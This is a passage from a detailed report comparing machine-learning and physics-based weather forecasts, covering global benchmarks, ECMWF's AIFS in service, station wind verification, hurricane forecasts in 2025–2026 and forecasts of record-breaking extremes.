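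The count also depends on which targets are on the list. HRES's wins were mostly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training gave errors little weight. Excluding the highest level, at a pressure of 50 hPa or about 20 km up, raised GraphCast's share of significant wins to 96.9%, and excluding the two highest levels raised it to 99.7%. A summary on DeepMind's website by Lam, Sanchez and Willson (2023) gives another count, 89.3% of 2,760 targets. The main list left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases. Results on many targets are also correlated, since a model that forecasts the pressure pattern well at day five will usually do so at day five and a half.

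GraphCast's error was 7 to 14% lower than that of HRES on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, the field's customary headline measure, which traces large weather systems about 5.5 km up. Some of this gain could have come from blurring, which lowers root-mean-square error. Lam and colleagues therefore fitted the best possible smoothing filter to both models and compared them again. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of targets, so blurring explained little of its lead.

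A year later, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reported that GenCast, DeepMind's diffusion model, had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in 2019. The preprint, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023), gives 97.4%. The biggest gains, of 10 to 30%, were often in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity low in the atmosphere. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the targets are not independent. When scored by the RMSE of the ensemble average, GenCast was significantly better on 78% of targets.

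Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, found that DeepMind's next ensemble model, FGN, had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets. But the average improvement was only 6.5%, and the largest was 18%.

### AIFS in daily service

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into service on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. Both run alongside the IFS and start from its analysis, so comparing them with the IFS shows the effect of the forecast model alone. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS is more accurate than the IFS on most variables, both near the ground and higher up. In the medium range, which at ECMWF extends to 15 days, its errors are typically 5 to 15% lower.

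If the IFS temperature forecast is off by 2 degrees on average, a reduction of that size would bring the error down to between 1.7 and 1.9 degrees. Few people would notice on any one day, but it is a large step for this field. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade of the IFS produced the biggest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. It improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent, and AIFS then beat the upgraded system by more than that.

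AIFS makes fewer large temperature errors, especially in still winter weather, when cold air collects near the ground. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the member states that use the forecasts, noted in October 2025 that machine-learning forecasts are also less "jumpy", meaning they change less from one run to the next. Forecasters value this because a warning that appears, vanishes and reappears is hard to act on.

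Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that the ensemble version's gains reach 25% for some variables above the surface. Measured at weather stations, its temperature forecasts are better at all lead times and its rain forecasts in the first half of the period. It does worse than the IFS on temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, and on wind speed at stations. Lang and Magnusson also list faults that a user would notice. The model puts traces of rain or snow over deserts, its cloud maps look blocky, and after day seven it sometimes forecasts unrealistic cold in high mountains and around the Red Sea.

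Blurring can lower the error of a single forecast, so Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, checked whether it explained the lead of the single-forecast AIFS. Magnusson measured how much the height of the 500 hPa surface varied between dates in six-day forecasts. The variation was 124 metres in the analyses, 121 in the IFS, 120 in AIFS, and 110 in the average of the IFS ensemble, which is smooth. On the scale of whole weather systems, AIFS therefore varies nearly as much as the IFS.

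Magnusson tentatively links the better scores to rain. Condensing water releases heat, and if a physics-based model puts a rain system in the wrong place, the misplaced heat can distort its forecast of the wider flow over the following days. AIFS forecasts smoother rain, and its errors grow more slowly around such events. Magnusson leaves open whether the smoothing itself helps or AIFS has smaller systematic errors in these conditions.

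### Hours of extra lead time

Percentage gains are hard to compare with the slow progress of earlier decades, so weather centres also express improvements as added lead time. A common measure is the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast departures from normal weather with the actual departures and equals 100% for a perfect match. ECMWF records how many days ahead this score falls below 80%. If that happens at 6.5 days for an old system and at 7 days for a new one, the gain is half a day.

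Estimates of AIFS's lead over the IFS differ. Moldovan and colleagues tested it on the weather of 2023 and found a lead of 12 to 24 hours for large-scale patterns in the northern hemisphere. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, estimated a lead of about eight hours for several machine-learning models in ECMWF's long-term record. Older versions of the IFS in the 2023 test probably explain some of the difference. Haiden and colleagues also observed that the gap tends to shrink unless developers retrain the networks on recent analyses. For rain, Haiden and Chevallier estimate a gain of half a day to a day.

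At the earlier pace of about a day per decade, a gain of eight hours equals about three years of progress, and a gain of a full day equals ten. AIFS achieved the gain within two years of ECMWF's first experiments with such models in 2023.

The American weather agency, NOAA, introduced three models of its own on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch. AIGFS makes a single forecast, and AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts. HGEFS pools those 31 with another 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports the agency's early results, in which AIGFS is comparable to its physics-based counterpart and AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours over GEFS.

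This figure may look better than ECMWF's partly because the American models were less accurate to begin with. Haiden and colleagues put the IFS's lead over other centres' physics-based models at about a third of a day, so a network that beats GEFS by a day might not beat the IFS by a day.

| Source | Systems compared | What the score covered | Extra lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and colleagues | AIFS and IFS, 2023 weather | Large-scale patterns, northern hemisphere | 12 to 24 hours |
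| Haiden and colleagues | Several networks and IFS, up to 2025 | Large-scale patterns, northern hemisphere outside the tropics | About 8 hours |
| Haiden and Chevallier | AIFS and IFS in daily service | Rain | 12 to 24 hours |
| insideHPC | AIGEFS and GEFS, early results | Ensemble skill | 18 to 24 hours |

In NOAA's first tests, HGEFS consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensemble. This would be expected if the two kinds of model make somewhat different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel when the forecasts are combined. It also means that the physics-based model still adds information, even where it is less accurate on its own.

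According to NOAA (2025), a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that the agency's savings figures leave out the computing used for training, and that much of the gain in skill comes from training on analyses, many of them produced by older physics-based systems. In a 2026 upgrade, the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, fine-tuned AIGFS on four years of NOAA's own analyses. It also replaced the point-by-point squared error with a loss that compares weather patterns by size, from continental to local. Together with longer training chains, these changes reduced blurring and improved the rain forecasts.

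### Wind at 9,246 stations

The clearest evidence that AIFS is not better than IFS in general comes from *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, by Kocsis and Baran (2026) of the University of Debrecen. They compared the AIFS and IFS ensemble forecasts that ECMWF issued between July and November 2025, checking predicted wind speeds ten metres above the ground, one to 15 days ahead, against readings from 9,246 weather stations worldwide.

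The raw IFS forecasts were better than those of AIFS at every lead time. The CRPS of AIFS was about 4% worse, and the average error of its middle forecast was about 3% worse. On their own, both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a baseline that listed a station's 50 most recent readings. Both were too narrow, so the observed wind often fell outside the range of their members.

Kocsis and Baran then post-processed both sets of forecasts. Their simpler method replaces the 50 members with a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. It computes the centre and width of the curve from the ensemble:

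centre = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

width² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

For each station and lead time, a program chooses the values of a, b, c and d that gave the best CRPS over the previous 60 days. At a sheltered station, for example, the ensemble might average 8 metres per second with a variance of 1. If a is −0.5, b² is 0.75, c² is 1 and d² is 1.25, the corrected forecast is centred on 5.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1.5. The correction lowers a forecast that is usually too high at that station and widens a range that was too narrow.

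After this step, most of the gap between the systems disappeared. The IFS kept a significant lead for the first four days and again at day 15. From day five to day 12, AIFS was slightly ahead, but not significantly. A more flexible method gave similar results, with a somewhat larger lead for the IFS. Both corrected systems beat the baseline of recent readings until day 11.

Much of the IFS's lead therefore came from differences in local bias and spread, which post-processing can correct with a few parameters per station. Price and colleagues had scored the raw output of GenCast and the IFS ensemble, as is usual, and had left open how post-processing would affect the comparison. For wind, post-processing turned the IFS's clear lead into a near tie. National weather services usually correct forecasts before issuing them, so the near tie better reflects the forecasts their users receive.

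Kocsis and Baran point out the study's limits. The scores cover only 79 days, from 13 September to 30 November, because the first 60 days went into training the corrections. ECMWF has since replaced both systems with new versions.

The result also conflicts with ECMWF's own earlier tests, covering February to September 2024, in which the AIFS ensemble beat the IFS on station wind in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran mention the different period and choice of stations as possible reasons. Another likely cause is the IFS upgrade of November 2024, which came between the two tests and, according to Haiden and colleagues, improved the CRPS for winter wind in the northern hemisphere by 12% at day one and 6% at day ten.

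### What counts as the truth

Evaluators score forecasts by comparing them with ERA5, with a weather centre's own analysis, or with direct measurements from stations and balloons, and the choice can change the ranking.

Lam and colleagues and Price and colleagues scored each system against its own analysis. They used ERA5 as the reference for the networks, which were trained on it and started from it, and the operational analysis for the ECMWF forecasts, which started from that. Scoring both against ERA5 would have given the ECMWF forecasts an error at hour zero, merely because the two estimates of the current weather differ.

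Another feature of ERA5 could have given the networks an unfair advantage. For midnight and noon, Greenwich time, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis uses those from up to three hours later. A network that starts from ERA5's midnight state therefore benefits from later observations than the operational forecast does. Both teams avoided this by starting the networks only at 6:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also uses observations from only up to three hours later.

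Grading each model against its own reference can still favour one of them, because a smooth forecast compared with a smooth analysis tends to have a low RMSE. Haiden and colleagues give an example that involves only physics-based models. ECMWF's two-day forecasts of tropical winds about 1.5 km up do not lead those of other centres when each centre is graded against its own analysis, but they have the smallest overall error when compared with direct observations.

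A weather service could not have repeated the early benchmarks in daily use, because they relied on ERA5, which is not available in real time. Brocker (2026) describes a later comparison that started Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's forecast from the same initial conditions. Alet and colleagues made a similar check on GenCast, comparing a version fine-tuned on operational analyses with the IFS ensemble for all of 2023. They graded both against the same operational analysis. GenCast kept its advantage, which makes its original result much more convincing.

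ECMWF's analysis can also favour the IFS. Lang and Magnusson found that the AIFS ensemble can look worse than the IFS at short lead times when both are compared with the IFS analysis, but not when they are compared with station and balloon observations. This is probably because the analysis blends observations with a short IFS forecast, so it shares some of the IFS's errors and new IFS forecasts match it more closely.

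Stations avoid that problem, but a station measures one spot, while a model value is the average over a whole grid box. This mismatch adds an error that no forecast model can remove, and Magnusson shows that it makes up a large part of the error in the first days of a forecast. Evaluators can correct for some of it. ECMWF, for example, adjusts temperatures by 0.0065 degrees for every metre of difference between the station's height and the model's terrain, which comes to about 2 degrees for a valley station 300 metres below that terrain.

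Grid spacing matters more when forecasts are scored against stations, for the same reason. The IFS, at 9 km, fits about eleven grid boxes into one AIFS box of about 30 km. The finer grid can separate a ridge from the valley beside it, or a coast from open water, and these differences affect the wind. Kocsis and Baran offer this as a partial explanation for the IFS's lead in raw forecasts. Consistent with this, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS led on near-surface wind over Europe, and that its benefits were larger over flat, simple terrain than over complex terrain.

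The benchmarks compared forecasts on a coarser grid than the physics-based models use. Lam and colleagues scored HRES at 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator, although it runs at 0.1 degrees. Price and colleagues converted the IFS ensemble's forecasts from 0.2 to 0.25 degrees. This is a fair way to compare forecasts of large-scale weather, but it leaves out the local detail that the physics-based model uses most of its computing to produce.

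Rain forecasts show the effects of both grid spacing and smoothing. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS was clearly better than the IFS at forecasting moderate daily totals of 1 to 10 mm at stations, but worse above 10 mm, where it forecast too few events. ECMWF reports in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that AIFS is ahead on most variables, but describes the IFS as indispensable for high-resolution fields.

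### Why ECMWF retired the outside models

From 2023, ECMWF also experimentally ran networks that other organisations had developed, and published their forecasts. By early 2026 there were four: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. They ran twice a day, starting from the IFS analysis. ECMWF stopped running them in May 2026, when it upgraded the IFS.

In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) describe the test that prompted the decision. For the period from 21 January to 20 March 2026, they ran each model twice, once from the existing analysis and once from the analysis of the upgraded IFS. They checked the upper-air forecasts against the analysis each run started from, and the surface forecasts against station observations. The upgrade made the IFS's own forecasts more accurate but made no clear difference to those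 of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. Forecasts from GraphCast, Aurora and the version of AIFS then in service got worse.

The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned on recent operational analyses in the second phase of their training. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider this step essential for the best forecasts, but it also makes a network sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. With the new analysis, GraphCast forecast colder weather over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors there grew. The cause may be a change in how the upgraded IFS treats sea ice.

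ECMWF retrained AIFS, fine-tuning it partly on prototype data from the upgraded IFS, and released the new version on 12 May 2026, the same day as the IFS upgrade. According to ECMWF (2026), the new single-forecast version also predicts waves and snow cover better than the upgraded IFS.

Nobody was doing the same for the four outside models, and they were becoming outdated in other ways. Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast rain, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models. By September 2025 the physics-based IFS had slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather on upper-air scores, according to Haiden and colleagues. ECMWF also saw less need for the experiment now that the German, Canadian and American weather services publish machine-learning forecasts. Anyone who wants forecasts from the four models can run them on ECMWF's open data.

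## Hurricane forecasts in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

Hurricanes provide the strongest public evidence on whether the gains hold when the weather is dangerous (premise 2), which global averages can't settle. The evidence is strong because the models forecast hurricanes live and the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores their forecasts alongside its own official ones. In 2025 and 2026, a Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths more accurately than NHC forecasters did at most lead times, but it was not clearly better at predicting how strong the winds would be.

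The advantage extends beyond American waters. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. The two operational machine-learning ensembles improved on the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe.

### How the Center grades forecasts

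While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's maximum wind and the position of its centre at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and strength and measure each forecast's error. Track error is the distance between the forecast centre and the actual one. Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind, in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h).

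Some seasons bring harder storms than others, so the Center also compares each forecast with a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's current behaviour and the record of past storms. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as the percentage improvement on that baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecast missed a storm's position by 151 km on average, compared with 544 km for the baseline, a skill of 72%. DeepMind's model missed by 123 km, a skill of 77%.

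The grading also accounts for when model runs become available. The Center publishes its noon forecast (Greenwich time) at 3 pm, before the noon run of a large global model has finished, so forecasters take the 6 am run and shift it to match the storm's observed position at noon. The Center grades DeepMind's model in this shifted form, so the score reflects what forecasters could use.

### Storm tracks

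The 2025 results differ between the two oceans. The table shows average track errors, converted from nautical miles, for cases that both the Center and DeepMind forecast.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 51 km | 51 km |
| 2 days | 91 km | 77 km | 76 km | 72 km |
| 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 97 km | 84 km |
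| 4 days | 211 km | 207 km | 144 km | 105 km |
| 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 207 km | 162 km |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% lower than the official ones from one to three days ahead. The two were nearly level at four days, and DeepMind was slightly worse at five. In the eastern Pacific, there was no difference at one day, but DeepMind's errors were 27% lower at four days and 22% lower at five. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the Center in the Atlantic, which understates the gap at two and three days. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) overstates the lead by reporting a win at nearly every lead time. This is literally true of the Atlantic, but it includes near ties at 12 hours and four days.

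One season is also a small sample. The five-day comparison has only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many are successive forecasts of the same few long-lived storms. DeepMind's model became available too late for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) claims a gain of more than a day in lead time, equal to about a decade of progress, based on tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. In those tests, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The live Atlantic results from 2025 support the claim when DeepMind is compared with ECMWF's physics-based model. DeepMind's average error was 123 km at three days, while ECMWF's was 121 km at two days. The gain over the Center's forecasters was smaller. The official forecast reached an error of 123 km at about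 63 hours, so DeepMind was ahead by about nine hours.

For 2026, James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compiled forecast errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model had lower track errors than every other publicly available model. It did especially well at four and five days, and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days.

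Most of the strong storms behind that figure were in the Pacific. The Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had ten over the season, eight of them major. DeepMind already had a large lead at long range in the Pacific in 2025, so the 30% fits that pattern. But it is weak evidence about five-day forecasts in the Atlantic, where DeepMind had no lead in 2025.

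According to Franklin's preliminary figures, the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans in mid-October. The Center published its report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are likely in the spring of 2027. The Atlantic figures will cover ten named storms, only one of which became a hurricane.

Several of the people who evaluate DeepMind's model also helped develop or test it. Google DeepMind lists Franklin, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez as co-authors of its paper on the model, and Cangialosi and Martinez wrote the Center's verification report. These evaluators have a stake in the result, but the forecasts are made before the storm arrives and outsiders can repeat the calculations.

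### Storm intensity

A hurricane's track depends mostly on winds spanning thousands of kilometres, which coarse global models represent well, but its intensity depends on processes around a compact core. Meteorologists have therefore relied on regional physics-based models with fine grids to forecast intensity.

DeepMind's model has a grid of about 28 km, the same as many machine-learning models that predict intensity poorly. Its developers trained it on both global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it learned to predict maximum wind as well as the surrounding weather. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also does well, and Google DeepMind calls the reason an open research question.

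In the Atlantic in 2025, the average intensity error of DeepMind's model was within 1.5 knots of the official forecast's at every lead time, and at three days both missed by 14.6 knots. In the eastern Pacific the official forecast was better at every lead time, with a three-day error of 10.5 knots against the model's 12.9. In 2026, up to 6 September, the model was about as accurate as the official forecast, but the Center's corrected consensus (HCCA), which combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their known biases, did better than both. HCCA was not ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, when its three-day error was 17.7 knots.

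AIFS did far worse on intensity, although it is good at tracks. WPLG Local 10 describes its 2025 intensity forecasts as worse than simple climatology, meaning that a forecaster would have done better to assume that each storm would behave like past ones. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill in the Center's tables, so the weakness is not unique to machine learning.

AIFS's grid is too coarse to represent a storm's inner core, and its training on squared error smooths out the strongest winds. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) addresses these problems by correcting AIFS's output without changing the model.

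*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes how two small machine-learning models, a set of decision trees and a neural network for spatial patterns, correct the AIFS wind forecast. Both receive the AIFS forecast for the area around the storm and the storm's observed position and strength at the start. They learned from storms of 2016 to 2024 how far off AIFS tends to be in a given situation. A weighted average of their outputs, 60% from the trees and 40% from the network, is added to the AIFS wind forecast.

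Allen and colleagues then tested the correction on 70 storms from 2025 that were not in its training data. The table gives average errors in maximum wind over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. Rapid intensification means a rise of at least 30 knots within 24 hours.

| System | All oceans | North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Rapid intensification, same two oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, uncorrected | 28.9 knots | 35.3 knots | 71.1 knots |
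| AIFS, corrected | 10.8 knots | 11.0 knots | 20.9 knots |
| DeepMind | 10.2 knots | 10.7 knots | 23.8 knots |
| Official forecast | none issued | 10.7 knots | 20.1 knots |

The correction cut the error almost threefold because nearly all of the error was bias. AIFS had forecast winds 28.8 knots too weak on average, and the correction reduced this bias to 1.9 knots. The shortfall ranged from 11 knots in the northern Indian Ocean to 71 knots in rapidly intensifying storms, so adding 29 knots to every forecast would not have worked.

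This table shows no statistically significant differences between the corrected AIFS, DeepMind and the official forecast. For rapid intensification, this is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because the 95% confidence interval for the corrected AIFS is wide, from about 15 to 29 knots. In these cases, all three systems forecast winds about 20 knots too weak on average. The comparison slightly favours the two machine-learning systems because it used runs that would have finished too late for the official forecast. Allen and colleagues retrained their correction with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change.

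These tests used past storms, and as of August ECMWF had not yet turned the correction into a real-time system. ECMWF planned to stress-test the correction with specialist forecasters, for example at Météo-France. The version that Allen and colleagues tested also applies only to the single AIFS forecast, whereas hurricane forecasters rely more on ensembles.

Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, designed, programmed, trained and evaluated the correction in a few hours. Allen set the goal, the permitted data and the test, and had the model simplify its overcomplicated first design. The Cambridge and ECMWF researchers then checked the results. This is a small but direct case of general-purpose AI improving a weather forecast, so it is relevant to premise 5, the link between forecasts and the general pace of AI.

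### Hurricane Isaias

The two kinds of model gave clearly different forecasts for Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. Its winds reached 120 miles an hour (about 190 km/h) in the Gulf, and it came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

Physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land in Louisiana or Mississippi, while machine-learning models favoured a stronger, faster storm heading for Alabama or the Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start.

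*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a North Carolina weather technology company. HurriLab graded the ensembles with the fair energy score, which extends the CRPS to positions on a map. DeepMind's ensembles came first, followed by the ensemble version of AIFS and NOAA's machine-learning ensemble. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year average.

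HurriLab also measured errors in place and time separately, which an average track error does not do. For a storm moving at 20 km/h, a 150 km error could mean that the forecast put landfall in the right town but seven or eight hours late, or at the right time but 150 km down the coast. Three days ahead, DeepMind's ensembles predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late.

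The Center issues warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous conditions to reach the coast. If it had relied on a forecast that put their arrival 24 hours too late, people would have had about 12 hours to prepare. This could have happened if forecasters had used only the physics-based ensembles, but they had AI models to look at as well.

The Isaias forecasts show that machine-learning models can be right days ahead when physics-based models are badly wrong, but not how often that happens. Two equally good models would each beat the other on about half of all storms, and journalists are more likely to write about a storm on which the models disagreed. The agreement among several machine-learning models on a more easterly track is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of them learned from the same reanalysis and may share its errors.

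HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, made a similar point while he was still science officer at the Center. He said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the Center does not like to judge a new tool by one success or failure, and that traditional models had done better on some storms in 2025. Hogsett led the Center's adoption of AI models and is another co-author of DeepMind's paper. HurriLab's results for Isaias are also preliminary. The case for DeepMind's model rests on its track errors over two seasons, and Isaias illustrates how such errors can matter on a coast.

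### Hurricane Lowell and steady forecasts

When a model's forecast shifts, the Center's forecasters adjust theirs a little and wait to see whether the next runs confirm the change. Copying the best model every six hours might suit a forecaster who only wanted a low average error, but officials have to act on what the Center publishes. Evacuations are expensive and hard to reverse, and people may stop trusting a forecast that keeps changing.

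Suppose four successive runs of a model put a hurricane's landfall 0, 120, 20 and 100 km east of a city, and the storm lands 100 km east. The model's errors are 100, 20, 80 and 0 km, an average of 50 km. A forecaster who moves a third of the way towards each new run would publish 0, 40, 33 and 56 km, with a larger average error of 68 km. But the published landfall would move a total of only 69 km, compared with 300 km for the model's. Officials who followed the raw model would have warned the town where the storm lands, cancelled the warning and issued it again within 12 hours.

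Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026, shows the trade-off. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average track error for the storm, lower than the official forecast's. But its early forecasts varied erratically before they settled on the eastward shift, while the Center moved its forecast east in small steps. Franklin judged that the official forecast found the right track sooner and had steadier timing, so warnings could have gone up earlier.

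The Miami Herald reports that AI models' forecasts generally change less from run to run than those of physics-based models. ECMWF's advisory committee observed the same pattern in routine forecasts. Lowell may be an exception. The smoothness of AI forecasts can also make them miss small wobbles near landfall, which may move the worst damage by 50 miles or more.

So some of DeepMind's lead over the Center comes from a deliberate choice by the Center. The Center also measures the consistency of its forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts were more accurate and more consistent than those of the leading American, European and British physics-based models. DeepMind's model was too new for that comparison.

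### An official forecast that already uses AI

The comparison is also complicated because the Center's forecasters can see DeepMind's output before they write their own forecast. They first used such models in live operations in the 2025 season. Hogsett said in the National Weather Service interview that forecasters began to use the models as guidance for official forecasts as they gained experience during the season.

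Any help the forecasters took from the model narrowed the measured gap between their errors and its own. The 15 to 18% lead in the Atlantic may therefore understate how far the model would have beaten forecasters who had never seen it. The corrected consensus may also move closer to the model, because the Center was due to review the models in its consensus forecasts before the 2026 season.

Comparing DeepMind with physics-based models avoids this problem but exaggerates what the public gained, because nobody bases warnings on a single model alone. The Center's forecasters had long improved on the physics-based models by combining them. ECMWF's model was the best single model for Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025, but it had about 5% less skill than the official forecast at most lead times. The public's gain is the difference between the official forecast with AI and the one the Center would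 have issued without it, and nobody can observe the forecast without AI.

In 2025, official track errors in the eastern Pacific were 15 to 30% below the five-year average and the lowest ever from one to five days ahead. AI may have contributed, but its share is hard to isolate because the baseline's errors were also 5 to 15% lower than usual at most lead times, which suggests the storms were easier to forecast.

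### Evacuations, losses and deaths

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm on 28 October 2025, is the most likely case of a machine-learning forecast helping people. NOAA reports that four days before landfall, the official forecast showed a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, with a track error of only 20 km. Google DeepMind says its model helped the National Hurricane Center predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall, which gave teams on the ground "critical time to prepare". Hogsett also called the AI guidance very valuable for this storm.

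Melissa's death toll can't show whether the forecast helped, because it is unknown how many people would have died with the forecast Jamaica would otherwise have received. Neither Google DeepMind nor the Center's verification report estimates that number or gives figures for earlier evacuations or avoided damage.

Other accounts are no more specific. WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026) reports that an extra day of warning "could influence" evacuation decisions on the Gulf Coast. In NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), administrator Neil Jacobs credits the agency's forecasting with the early warnings needed to protect lives and property in 2026, but does not say how much AI contributed.

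Isaias would be a good storm for studying whether AI forecasts affected evacuations, because the AI and physics-based models disagreed by a day and by several counties. Researchers could compare the time of each county's evacuation order with the forecasts its officials had then, and ask what the officials would have done with only the physics-based forecast.

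## Whether the gains hold for record-breaking weather

Most hurricanes resemble storms in the networks' training data, so good hurricane forecasts are only partial evidence for premise 2, that the gains hold when it matters. Record-breaking weather is a harder test because it goes beyond anything in the historical record for its place and season, and the networks learn only from that record. Physics-based models don't have this limit, since the equations of the atmosphere hold at 45 degrees as well as at 35.

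Studies from 2026 disagree on whether machine learning forecasts record-breaking weather better than physics-based models do. An April study of networks that make a single forecast found that a physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind. Two October studies of ensembles found that machine learning was more accurate for record temperatures, though not always for record wind. The studies tested different networks, but much of the disagreement comes from evaluating them on different days and against different data. The October evidence is stronger for heat, and there is hardly any evidence on record rain.

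### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified every local record in 2018 and 2020 over land outside Antarctica. For each of 244,450 grid cells and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years on which most of the networks had trained. They counted any value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

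One heatwave can break records in hundreds of cells and at several times, so these records are not separate events. They are still rare: with two checks a day in every cell, heat records turned up in about one check in 1,100. A yearly average therefore gives almost no information about them.

The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a network from a team in Shanghai, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower errors than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three networks did for wind. On the record cases alone, HRES was better for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. Results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis.

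The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records that did occur would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem extrapolating. They expected ensembles to have a similar problem, because ensembles are trained on the same data, but they did not test any.

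Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models "too quickly" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, pointed out that the three networks belong to an "older generation".

### Grading only the days that broke a record

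Zhang's main score counts only the cases in which a record occurred. A forecaster graded this way does best by exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that on certain days there is a 20% chance of 40 degrees, which would be a record, and an 80% chance of 34. The forecast with the lowest squared error over all such days is the average, 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 34 = 35.2 degrees. The table compares this forecast with two others.

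| Forecast | RMSE on record days | RMSE on all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 35.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Always 40 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 40 on a random fifth of days, 34 on the rest | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Always forecasting 40 is exactly right on record days but a false alarm on four days out of five. Always forecasting the average is the best of the three over all days, but it never predicts a record.

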